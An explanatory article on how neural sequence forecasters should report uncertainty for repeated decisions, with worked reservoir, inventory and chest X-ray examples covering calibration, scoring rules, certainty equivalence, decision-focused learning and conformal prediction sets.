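# Reporting uncertainty from neural sequence models for decisions made over time

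## Sequence models, predictions and repeated decisions

A neural sequence model is a neural network that takes the items observed so far, in order, and predicts the items that follow. The items can be words, daily sales, blood glucose readings or the steps of a software agent working through a task. The prediction is usually a predictive distribution, which gives a probability for every value the next item could have. People and programs act on these predictions, then act again an hour or a day later from the position their last action left them in. What a model should report about its uncertainty depends on both the prediction and the series of decisions based on it.

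*Joint distribution of upstream runoff governs downstream river-discharge prediction uncertainty* (2026), for example, describes a network that estimates how much water runs off the land into a river. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries memory from one step to the next, and it takes 365 days of rainfall, temperature and other weather data as input.

### From one step to a whole future

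A model that predicts only the next item can still yield a distribution over an entire future, thanks to the chain rule of probability. For three days, given a history h:

p(y₁, y₂, y₃ | h) = p(y₁ | h) × p(y₂ | h, y₁) × p(y₃ | h, y₁, y₂)

*How Generative Models Generate* (2026) notes that this formula holds for any joint distribution, so using it requires no assumptions about rivers or words. Any error comes from the factors the network has learned. One network normally supplies all the factors, and only its input changes from step to step. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) warns against the common idea that each factor needs its own model.

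Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. For the day after, it gives a 60% chance if tomorrow is wet and 20% if tomorrow is dry. The four possible two-day futures then have probabilities 0.18 (wet, wet), 0.12 (wet, dry), 0.14 (dry, wet) and 0.56 (dry, dry). These sum to 1, and the chance of rain on the second day is 0.18 + 0.14, or 32%. With more days or finer categories, the list of futures soon grows too long to write down, so a computer samples from it instead. It draws tomorrow's weather using the model's probabilities, adds the draw to the history, runs the network again and repeats. A long forecast made by feeding a model's output back into it is called a rollout. During training, the network's input at every step is a real history, but in a rollout the input includes its own earlier predictions, with no observations to correct them.

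Many forecasting models provide less than this. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) treats every forecaster, from classical linear regressions to the newest networks, as a way to estimate the distribution of the future given the past. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, typically forecast time series as single values or as quantiles (levels that the outcome stays below with a stated probability). Diffusion models, which turn random noise into samples, can produce whole future paths. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) uses networks that output only one number and are trained with squared error, so that number estimates the average next value. Feeding it back into the network to forecast further ahead adds no randomness, so the same history always produces the same future path.

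### Decisions that repeat

*Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Büyüktahtakın, 2026) describes sequential decision making as a pattern of deciding, observing and deciding again. A problem is sequential when someone acts repeatedly, each action changes what remains possible later, and information arrives between actions.

The history hₜ at step t consists of every observation and action so far. The decision-maker chooses an action aₜ, an outcome yₜ follows, and the result is a loss ℓ(hₜ, aₜ, yₜ). The usual aim is to find a policy (a rule that turns histories into actions) that minimizes the expected sum of these losses over all steps. The action may depend only on hₜ. This rules out working out the ideal plan for each simulated future separately, because the decision-maker has to choose a single action without knowing which future will occur.

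An imaginary reservoir can hold 100 million cubic metres of water and contains 90 million this morning. Each morning the operator receives a seven-day inflow forecast and decides how much to release that day, from nothing up to 4 million, the most that the channel through the town below can carry. Tomorrow's storage is today's storage plus inflow minus release, and anything above 100 million goes over the emergency spillway. The penalty is 1 for each million cubic metres released, because the town will want that water in August, and 50 for each million spilled.

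Now suppose 1 million cubic metres flow in on each of the first three days and a storm brings 13 million on the fourth. An operator who waits until the fourth morning starts that day at 93 million, releases 4 million and still spills 2 million, for a total loss of 104. If the releases had begun one day earlier, nothing would have spilled and the loss would have been 8. But if the storm turns away, the early release wastes 4 million cubic metres that waiting would have saved. Waiting a day gives the operator a better forecast but one less day to release water.

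The operator's releases do not change the rain, but in other problems the action affects the outcome being predicted. An insulin dose changes the next glucose reading, and an agent that deletes a file changes every later step of its task. In these cases the prediction must also take the action as an input, p(yₜ | hₜ, aₜ).

### One forecast in four forms

Suppose the model's predictive distribution for inflow on day 4 puts 5% probability on 1 million cubic metres, 30% on 2, 30% on 3, 20% on 5, 10% on 8 and 5% on 13.

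The operator could receive it as a point prediction, such as the mean, 4, or the median, 3, but could not infer the 13 from either number. The choice between mean and median often depends on the loss used in training. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) explains that squared error pulls a network's output towards the mean and absolute error pulls it towards the median.

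A prediction interval adds a range. Here the 90% interval runs from 2 to 8, with 5% of the probability on each side. *QDeepGR4J* (2025), which joins neural networks to a conventional rainfall-runoff model, gives such 90% bounds several steps ahead for rivers in South Australia. From the full distribution, the operator can also see that the inflow has a 5% probability of exceeding 8, and that it would then be 13.

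All of that concerns day 4 alone. The model can also supply simulated futures, each a complete week. Four of them might look like this:

| Simulated future | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 | Week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest storm | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Large storm | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 23 |
| Late storm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
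| Storm misses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Averaging these weeks day by day gives a line that never rises above 3.75, although two of the four weeks peak at 6 and 8. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that this smoothness is mathematically correct, but that such a line does not forecast any week that could happen. An operator with enough simulated futures can recover the other forms by counting. Producing simulated futures from those forms requires assumptions about how one day's inflow depends on another's.

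Operators at Lake Mendocino in northern California work with two of these forms at once. Their old rules made them release water to make room for the next storm regardless of the forecast, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025). A revised manual, which the US Army Corps of Engineers approved in October 2025, lets them keep some of that water when forecasts allow. Talbot and Yeates (2026), in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, calculate that those forecasts must be good three to five days ahead, because releasing the extra water takes two days and the water then takes one to three days to pass a flood-prone town downstream.

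The Corps's draft assessment tied that discretion to a five-day forecast with a single value at each time, as RRFC's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO)*, a local flood-control district's page, records. The county water agency meanwhile sends the Corps release recommendations based on a range of possible outcomes, at least once a day in winter and spring, according to Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations*. CW3E's *Section 2.7 Reservoir Management Tools*, from a weather research centre at Scripps, describes the tool behind them. It takes 61 simulated inflow futures reaching 15 days ahead, runs each one through a model of the reservoir, and compares the share that pass a storage limit with a tolerance set in advance. For the first four days the tolerance is zero. (These inflow forecasts come from the National Weather Service's hydrological system and not from a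 neural sequence model, but the choice of form is the same.)

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the share of cases in which the outcome falls inside the reported interval. Over 200 mornings, 90% intervals should contain about 180 of the inflows. If they contain 150, coverage is 75% and the intervals are too narrow. Conformal prediction is one way to set the width from a model's past errors.

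Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. On days with a stated 20% chance of high inflow, high inflow should occur about one time in five. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Suppose high inflow occurs on 36 days out of 360. A forecaster who states 10% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the operator learns only the overall frequency of high inflow, which is already available from historical records.

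That forecaster's predictions lack sharpness. Sharpness is how narrow or concentrated a forecast is, whether or not it is right. Suppose a second forecaster studies the weather maps and picks out 60 days that look stormy. High inflow comes on 24 of those days and on 12 of the other 300. Stating 40% on the stormy-looking days and 4% on the rest is also calibrated, and it is much more useful. Sharpness alone is not enough to make a forecast useful, because anyone can state probabilities such as 90% and 0%, whether or not they are accurate.

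A neural flood model can give sharp forecasts that understate their error. *A Geometry-Informed Neural Operator surrogate of LISFLOOD-FP for rapid pluvial-fluvial flood forecasting* (2026) reports sets of 50 simulated floods for the Italian city of Forlì, each flood with slightly different rain and river inputs. The forecasts were very sharp, with only 8% of locations having a flood probability between 5% and 95%. But the typical spread within a set was 0.72 times the error of the set's average, and a well-calibrated set would have a ratio near 1. The spread may be too small partly because the simulations varied the rain and river inputs but not the network itself.

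Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and sharpness. A scoring rule assigns a penalty S(p, y) to a forecast p once the outcome y is known. It is proper if a forecaster who believes q can never lower the expected penalty by stating something else, and strictly proper if stating anything else always raises it. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 proposed the penalty (p − y)², with y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², whose slope in p is 2(p − q), so the minimum is at p = q. The distance |p − y| is not proper, because someone who believes 30% minimises the expected penalty by stating 0%. Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, −log p(y), which is larger the less probability the forecast gave to what happened.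 Language models minimise the same score when they learn to predict the next word. For numerical outcomes, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole distribution with the observed value. If 8 million flows in on day 4, the distribution above scores 3.15, while a point prediction of 4 million scores 4.

| Forecaster | 60 stormy-looking days | Other 300 days | Calibrated | Average Brier penalty |
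|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the base rate | 10% | 10% | Yes | 0.090 |
| Reads the maps | 40% | 4% | Yes | 0.072 |
| Reads the maps, overconfident | 90% | 0% | No | 0.115 |

The overconfident forecaster has real information and still does worse than the almanac. Under the logarithmic score, it would receive an infinite penalty, because high inflow came on 12 days when it had stated a probability of zero. The choice among proper rules therefore matters, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is.

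### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process, so more knowledge would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance that more data could remove. An operator would like to know which of them is making a forecast wide, because only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to take more measurements.

The common way to separate them starts from several predictions for the same case, for instance from an ensemble of networks trained separately. It measures the spread of each prediction by its entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Then:

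entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the single predictions + disagreement between them

The left side measures total uncertainty, the average entropy measures the aleatoric part, and the disagreement (technically, mutual information) measures the epistemic part. If two networks both give a storm a 50% chance, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network gives 10% and the other 90%, the average is still 50% and the total still 1 bit, but 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 are epistemic. These two cases can't be distinguished from the averaged prediction alone. For numerical outcomes, variance replaces entropy. If two networks' predictions, in millions, are centred on 2 and 6, each with a variance of 4, the average variance (4) is the aleatoric part, the variance of the two centres (also 4) is the epistemic part, and the total is 8.

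Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the type of model and its inputs. For example, changes in river flow caused by melting snow appear random to a network without snow data, but a gauge on the mountain would make much of that variation learnable. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the terms in the formula only estimate how much uncertainty would remain and how much would disappear with unlimited data. These estimates can be badly wrong. Two networks trained on the same dry decade may agree closely about a flood that neither has any basis for predicting, and the epistemic term is then close to zero. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition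 via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a condition under which the aleatoric estimate equals the true randomness, averaged over the cases that a model treats as alike. The spread of predicted probabilities has to match the real spread across those cases, which is hard to check for a river because each sequence of flows happens only once.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also argue that the measure of uncertainty should follow from the decision. Their measure is the loss a person expects after taking the best action available under the forecast. This equals the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if it is the logarithmic score. The reservoir operator, for whom spilling a given volume of water is fifty times as bad as releasing it, would get neither the variance nor the entropy.

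### Three ranges that look alike

The 90% interval from 2 to 8 is a range for the inflow on one particular day. A confidence interval for the average inflow is usually much narrower. If the operator had records of 400 independent days with the same distribution as day 4, the 90% confidence interval for their long-run average would run from about 3.8 to 4.2. With 40,000 days it would shrink to between 3.98 and 4.02, but the interval for a single day would still be 2 to 8. An operator who used the average's interval to plan for a single day would underestimate how far that day's inflow could be from the average.

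A range of probabilities bounds a probability rather than the amount of water, though the two kinds of range look similar when written down. For example, a forecaster might say that the chance of more than 8 million on day 4 is between 2% and 10%. This kind of range is suitable when the forecaster's evidence doesn't support a single figure such as 5%.

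## When a single predicted value is enough

Some decisions need only one number from a forecast. Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) showed that, for a certain class of problems, the best action under uncertainty is the same as if every unknown quantity were certain to equal its mean. This property, called certainty equivalence, requires linear dynamics (the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the action and some noise), a quadratic cost, and additive noise, whose size depends on neither the state nor the action. When it holds, an interval or a full distribution cannot improve the decision.

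### Why the mean can suffice

Give the reservoir operator a different task, which is to keep storage near a target. The penalty is the square of tomorrow's distance from the target plus the square of the release, and the channel has no limit. Storage is 2 million cubic metres above target, and the inflow has the day 4 distribution from the previous section, with mean 4 and variance 7.8. If the operator releases u, the expected penalty is

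E[(2 + y − u)²] + u² = (6 − u)² + 7.8 + u²

because the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. The variance enters as a constant that no release can change. The best release is 3, with an expected penalty of 25.8. If the inflow were certain to be 4, the best release would still be 3 and the penalty would be 18.

To see why this extends over many days, write the next state as x′ = ax + bu + w, where the noise w has mean m and variance s², and let the cost be qx′² + ru². The expected cost is q(ax + bu + m)² + qs² + ru², and the best action is

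u* = −qb(ax + m) / (r + qb²)

which does not contain s². Substituting it back gives a cost of qr(ax + m)² / (r + qb²) + qs², which is again a quadratic in x plus a constant. On the day before, the operator therefore faces a future cost of the same shape, and the argument repeats back to the present. Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014), in *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*, give the version for many variables at once.

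Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, states the result for the first action of a plan. Later actions depend on what happens in the meantime, so the operator still needs a new mean every morning. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a lecture with code, checks the theorem on a single variable while raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 3. The best rule pushes back by about 0.52 times the current deviation at every noise level, while the expected loss due to noise rises from zero to about 250.

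A network trained with squared error estimates the mean, which is the output such problems need. Small errors in the model of the dynamics also do little harm. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) analyses a controller that fits a linear model to data and then treats it as exact. The resulting performance loss grows with the square of the error in the model's parameters, so cutting a small error to a tenth cuts the loss to about a hundredth. An earlier method allowed for model uncertainty, but its guaranteed limit on this loss shrank only in proportion to the error.

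### Removing the assumptions

A single predicted value is no longer enough when noise grows with the action, because the variance then depends on the action chosen. Suppose a glucose reading is 60 points above target and the loss is the square of the remaining gap. A dose meant to lower the reading by u does so on average, with a standard deviation of u/2. The expected loss is (60 − u)² + 0.25u², which is smallest at u = 48, so the best dose aims to close less than the full gap. Aiming for the full 60 gives an expected loss of 900 instead of 720.

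Limits on states and actions can also make a single predicted value insufficient. Chuang and colleagues show that these limits make the future cost piecewise quadratic, and noise can move the system from one piece to another. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the starting states from which the mean is still enough. For a building heated and cooled through its floor slabs, those states covered the whole operating range, so the mean can be enough even when there are limits.

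Relying on the mean inflow can lead to a poor decision for the reservoir under its original penalties (1 per million released, 50 per million spilled), because any water above 100 million spills. Suppose the reservoir holds 95 million on the morning of day 4, and consider that day alone. The mean inflow of 4 million would bring storage to 99 million, so no release would seem necessary. But there is a 10% chance of an inflow of 8 million, which would spill 3 million, and a 5% chance of an inflow of 13 million, which would spill 8 million. With no release, the expected spill is 0.1 × 3 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.7 million, for an expected penalty of 35. Releasing the maximum of 4 million incurs a penalty of 4 and leaves a 5% chance of spilling 4 million, for a total expected penalty of 14.

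Certainty equivalence can fail even with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost if actions affect how much the decision-maker learns, which control theorists call the dual effect. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) studies measurements whose signal scales with the action. In a one-variable version with measurement noise of variance 1, an action of size 1 reduces the state variance from 4 to 0.8, while an action of zero leaves it at 4. A controller that uses only the mean does not account for the benefit of that reduction. However, *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes an example by Derpich and Yüksel in which actions affect the estimation error but a certainty-equivalent controller is still optimal.

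The remaining condition is that the cost is quadratic. *Certainty equivalence* (2024), a set of lecture notes, proves that if the cost is instead the plain distance between action and outcome, acting on the mean costs at most three times the optimum. In an example that comes close to this bound, the outcome is −1 with probability 99% and 99 with probability 1%, and the only actions are −1 and +1. The mean is 0, equally far from both actions, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Choosing −1 costs 1 on average, and choosing +1 costs 2.96. The proof assumes that errors in both directions count equally, which isn't true in most businesses.

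### Ordering stock

A shop orders stock once for the coming week. Demand follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Each unit of unmet demand costs the shop 9 in lost profit, and each unsold unit costs 1.

If the shop orders the mean, it will on average be 7.98 units short and have 7.98 units left over, though only one of the two happens in any week. The expected cost is 9 × 7.98 + 7.98 = 79.8.

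Now consider one more unit on top of an order of x. With probability P(demand > x) that unit sells and saves 9, and otherwise it is left over and costs 1. The shop should keep adding units until the two sides balance:

9 × P(demand > x) = 1 × P(demand ≤ x)

This gives P(demand ≤ x) = 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The right order is the 90% quantile of demand, 125.6 units, which is also the upper end of an 80% prediction interval with equal tails. The average shortage falls to 0.95 units and the average surplus rises to 26.6, so the expected cost is 35.1. In general, the right quantile level is the cost of a missing unit divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a surplus unit.

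The shop cannot work out the order of 125.6 from the mean alone. For a product with the same mean, it should order 106.4 if the standard deviation is 5 and 151.3 if it is 40. The ceiling of three does not apply here either. If a missing unit cost 99, ordering the mean would cost 15 times as much as ordering the right quantile.

### Which feature of the distribution?

A forecaster could report only 125.6, the best point forecast for this shop, but a reader who took it for expected sales would be badly misled. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that a request for "a forecast" is meaningless until someone names the feature of the distribution to report, such as the mean or a quantile, or specifies the error measure in advance. The error measure determines which feature to report. Squared error leads to the mean, absolute error to the median, and a loss of 9 per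 unit when the forecast is too low and 1 per unit when it is too high to the 90% quantile.

Gneiting uses a simulated asset with a highly volatile daily value to demonstrate the problem. A statistician knows the process exactly and reports the true mean each day. An optimist always predicts 5, and a pessimist always predicts 0.05. Their average errors over 100,000 forecasts were as follows.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error as a share of the outcome | Error as a share of the forecast |
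|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Statistician told the measure beforehand | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing, beats the statistician on two measures, and the optimist beats the statistician on a third. Once the statistician knows the measure and reports the matching feature, the statistician beats both. The error as a share of the outcome is the most misleading of the four measures because it rewards forecasts that are far too low. In three business surveys from 1995 to 2007 that Gneiting cites, 44% to 52% of respondents used it.

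For some features of a distribution, no error measure makes the true value always the best report. Gneiting proves that conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst few percent of outcomes, is one of them. This is a problem for anyone who wants a one-number forecast of how bad a bad case would be.

Recent forecasting networks have a related problem with the median. *When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested 12 time-series foundation models, which are large networks that forecast series they were not trained on. Seven of them give the median as their point forecast. For a product that often sells nothing, the median is zero whether the chance of a sale is 1% or 49%. Suppose the product never sells more than one unit a day and the shop's costs are as before. At a 49% chance of a sale, stocking nothing costs 4.41 a day on average and stocking one unit costs 0.51. At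 1%, stocking nothing costs 0.09 and stocking one unit costs 0.99. The shop should therefore stock one unit in the first case and none in the second, but the median forecast is zero in both.

Schoess and von Wangenheim used each model's point forecasts to rank 64 future periods by how likely they were to contain a sale, a taxi pickup or some other event. No model beat a simple summary of past activity by more than 0.031 on any of five datasets, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Part of the problem was the use of medians as point forecasts, since most of the models that report medians ranked events better when the researchers averaged their predicted quantiles instead.

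### What including uncertainty is worth

Morgan and Henrion (2012), in *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know*, discuss a measure that puts a price on all this, the expected value of including uncertainty. Let a₀ be the action that would be best if the outcome were sure to equal its mean, and a* the action with the lowest expected loss under the whole distribution. Then

expected value of including uncertainty = E[ℓ(a₀, y)] − E[ℓ(a*, y)]

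Describing the uncertainty, instead of giving only a single predicted value, yields a gain of 79.8 − 35.1 = 44.7 for the shop and 35 − 14 = 21 for the reservoir at 95 million. The gain is zero for the operator who only has to stay near a target, because that operator would do the same thing either way. Uncertainty is still harmful in that case, since the operator would save 3.9 on average by knowing the inflow in advance.

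Certainty equivalence guarantees that reporting uncertainty adds no value, but it also adds none whenever the mean happens to lead to the best action. A shop that loses as much on each missing unit as on each surplus unit should order the median demand, which equals the mean if demand is normally distributed. A reservoir operator with only 60 million cubic metres in storage has no reason to release water for flood safety under any inflow in the forecast.

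Using the true distribution never gives the shop a higher expected cost than ordering the mean, but using a wrong distribution can. Suppose the forecaster reports a standard deviation of 100 when it is really 20. The shop then orders 228 units, at an expected cost of about 128, compared with 79.8 for ordering the mean. Understating the standard deviation does less harm. If the forecaster reports 5, the shop orders 106.4 units at an expected cost of 58.2, which is still better than ordering the mean because that amounts to treating the standard deviation as zero. In this example, the forecaster would have to overstate the standard deviation about threefold before the shop did better by ordering the mean.

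### Training on the decision itself

A defender of single outputs can still argue that the network should learn the order directly. If the training loss is 9 per missing unit and 1 per surplus unit, the output moves towards 125.6 and nobody needs to see a distribution. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) calls this decision-focused learning and contrasts it with training for accurate predictions and optimizing afterwards. According to *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025), JD.com put such a system into operation, Alibaba moved towards one, and a similar method succeeded in experiments at Amazon.

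Whether training a model on the decision's loss works better than estimating the distribution first depends on how good the model is. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) compare the two approaches for models with a fixed set of parameters in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. Training on the decision's loss gives better decisions when no setting of the parameters matches the true distribution. Suppose a shop needs the 90% quantile of demand, which has a long upper tail, but the model allows only normal curves. An ordinary fit follows the bulk of the data and may miss that quantile, whereas training on the shop's costs shifts the curve until the quantile is right, even though the rest of the curve fits less well. When some setting does match the true distribution and data are plentiful, estimating the distribution first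 gives better decisions. The extra cost then depends on the squared errors in the parameters, which standard statistical estimation makes as small as possible.

Real demand never fits a model exactly, which favours the end-to-end approach, but the gain may be small. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares forecasting models on retail food sales by the cost of the resulting stock, with a missing unit costing five times as much as a surplus one. An LSTM had the lowest root mean squared error, and a convolutional network had the lowest cost. Both cost about 18% less than a naive forecast, and their costs differed by less than 1%, so choosing the model by accuracy would have added very little to the cost.

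A bigger weakness of a trained order is that it fits only one set of costs. Suppose four buyers face the same demand as the shop, with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and differ only in their costs.

| Buyer | Cost per missing unit | Cost per surplus unit | Right order | Cost of right order | Cost of ordering 125.6 | Cost of ordering the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 99 | 1 | 146.5 | 53.3 | 120.3 | 797.9 |
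| Shop | 9 | 1 | 125.6 | 35.1 | 35.1 | 79.8 |
| Canteen | 1 | 1 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 27.5 | 16.0 |
| Fishmonger | 1 | 9 | 74.4 | 35.1 | 240.1 | 79.8 |

The fishmonger who uses the shop's number pays almost seven times the necessary cost. The shop has the same problem if its costs change, for example because it starts selling something that spoils. Neither the clinic nor the fishmonger can convert the shop's number into the one they need, because a 90% quantile of 125.6 is compatible with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, or a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 4.4. The clinic should order 146.5 in the first case and 130.2 in the second.

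Researchers have partial remedies. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) updates the model each time a new cost function is revealed, with guarantees on the accumulated loss, but the update comes after the decision it would have helped. *Multi-Task Predict-then-Optimize* (2022) trains one predictor on several decision problems together, which requires knowing those problems during training. The network could also take the costs as an input, but a network that gives the right order quantity for every ratio of costs has given every quantile of demand, which is equivalent to a predictive distribution.

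Self and Cheeseman (2013), in *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence*, draw the same conclusion from a simpler case. A scientist who measures the yield strength of steel does not know what engineers will build with it, so the scientist should publish a distribution and let each engineer apply their own costs. If the distribution is correct, every engineer can use it to find their best action.

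A learned distribution is only approximately correct, and it may serve some users much better than others. Omniprediction is the study of forecasts that are good for many losses at once. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes the aim as learning one model of a yes-or-no outcome and choosing the loss later, without retraining. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, prove that this has limits when forecasts come one after another and the outcomes can follow any pattern. They measure regret, the extra loss compared with the best of a few fixed predictors. For any forecaster, there is a sequence of T cases and a user, with losses between 0 and 1, whose expected regret is at least T/12, or 100 over 1,200 forecasts. The proof relies on users who switch abruptly from one action to another at some probability, with the switching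 point chosen after the outcomes are known. A supplier with four known customers can do better, because for a fixed, finite list of bounded losses, Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps every user's regret to the order of √T, so the average regret per forecast shrinks towards zero as T grows.

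## Prediction intervals and sets

A prediction interval gives less information than a full predictive distribution because it leaves out how likely each value inside it is. In exchange, a forecaster can attach a coverage guarantee that holds even if the network is poor. For outcomes that are not numbers, such as diagnoses, a prediction set (a list of possible answers) serves the same purpose.

### Building an interval from ten errors

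The simplest route to the guarantee is split conformal prediction. The forecaster trains the network on one part of the data and records its errors on another part, the calibration data, which the network has never seen. Suppose the shop's network misjudged demand in ten such weeks by these amounts, ignoring direction and sorted by size:

2, 5, 7, 9, 12, 14, 18, 21, 27, 34

For coverage of 1 − α with n past errors, the forecaster takes the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With ten past errors, the position for 80% coverage is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, so the forecaster uses the ninth error, which is 27. If the network now forecasts 104 units, the 80% interval runs from 77 to 131. For 90% coverage the position is 9.9, so the tenth error, 34, gives an interval from 70 to 138. For 95% coverage the position is 10.45, which rounds up to 11, but there are only ten errors, so the only interval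 with guaranteed 95% coverage is the whole number line. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 past errors, and a finite 99% interval at least 99.

The guarantee comes from ranking next week's error together with the ten past errors. If every ordering of these eleven errors is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to hold any rank. It is the largest with probability 1/11, so it is at most 34, the largest past error, with probability at least 10/11, or about 91%.

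That argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that the coverage then holds for any model, distribution and sample size. A bad network's intervals still have this coverage, but they are wide. The book calls the choice of score (the measure of how badly an outcome disagrees with the model) the most important decision in practice. Using the plain error as the score gives every week an interval of the same width. Dividing each error by the network's estimate of that week's variability gives volatile weeks wider intervals. For diagnoses, a common score is 1 minus the network's probability for the true diagnosis.

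The 91% is an average over many shops that each collect ten errors and then make one forecast. A shop whose ten weeks happened to be calm will have intervals that are too narrow until it collects more errors. Demand also differs between December and June, so sales are rarely exchangeable.

### Who needs only a set

Calibrated probabilities suit a decision-maker who wants the highest expected utility, because no rule for turning calibrated forecasts into actions has a higher expected utility than treating each forecast as true and choosing the best action under it. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) restates this older result.

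Their own subject is a more cautious decision-maker, who wants a level of utility that will be reached with probability 1 − α. This person chooses an action a(x) for each case x, along with a promised level ν(x), such that

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where u(a, y) is the utility of action a if the outcome is y. The aim is to make the promised level as high as possible on average. In a single case, the highest level that an action can promise is the α-quantile of its utility, which finance calls value at risk.

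This decision-maker can apply the max-min rule to a prediction set, choosing the action whose worst outcome within the set is best. Kiyani and colleagues tested the rule on chest X-rays with a table of utilities from 0 to 10. Suppose a network gives one patient a 70% chance of normal lungs and a 30% chance of COVID-19, and the prediction set contains both.

| Action | Utility if normal | Utility if COVID-19 | Expected utility | Worst utility in the set |
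|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 10 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Additional testing | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 4 |

Maximizing expected utility means sending the patient home. The max-min rule means more tests, with a promised utility of 4.

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives a short proof that, with probability at least 1 − α, the utility is at least its worst value over the set. The utility is at least that value whenever the true outcome lies in the set, which happens with probability at least 1 − α. The proof uses no property of the set except its coverage.

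Kiyani and colleagues also prove that, for α below 0.5, max-min is the best rule for someone who knows only the sets and their average coverage, in the sense that no other rule does better under the least favourable distribution consistent with that coverage. Their equivalence theorem shows that the max-min rule, applied to a well-chosen set, can also achieve the best average promise that anyone could make with full knowledge of the distribution.

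The theorem is surprising because a set discards so much information, but the argument is short. Let ν* be the utility levels guaranteed by the best policy a*. For each case, the outcomes under which a* achieves at least ν* form a set. This set has the required coverage because those outcomes occur with probability at least 1 − α, and the worst utility of a* over it is at least ν*. The max-min rule therefore guarantees at least as much as the best policy, and by Simeone's argument it cannot guarantee more than is achievable.

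The set in this proof depends on the utilities, so a hospital and an insurer with the same X-rays may need different sets. The theorem does not guarantee that a general-purpose 90% set is good enough for either. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, builds the set for one table of utilities. It uses the network's probabilities as estimates and adjusts a single number on calibration data until the sets reach the required coverage.

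In the X-ray test, acting on calibrated probabilities gave the highest average utility but chose no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. Risk-Averse Calibration with α = 0.02 reduced that share to below 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. In a second test, on film recommendations, the utility of recommending a film was the viewer's rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it was 0. Risk-Averse Calibration with α = 0.05 recommended 75% fewer of the films that viewers rated 1 or 2, and average utility fell by 15%. It also had higher average utility than three standard conformal methods combined with the max-min rule.

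The 60% figure depends as much on the utilities as on the probabilities. If the only possibilities are normal lungs and COVID-19, the table's utilities make taking no action the best choice in expectation until the chance of COVID-19 exceeds 43%, a threshold few doctors would accept. Someone who thinks a missed infection is much worse than the table implies can change the utilities and still maximize expected utility. The max-min rule is most useful to people who can't or won't put a number on how much worse it is.

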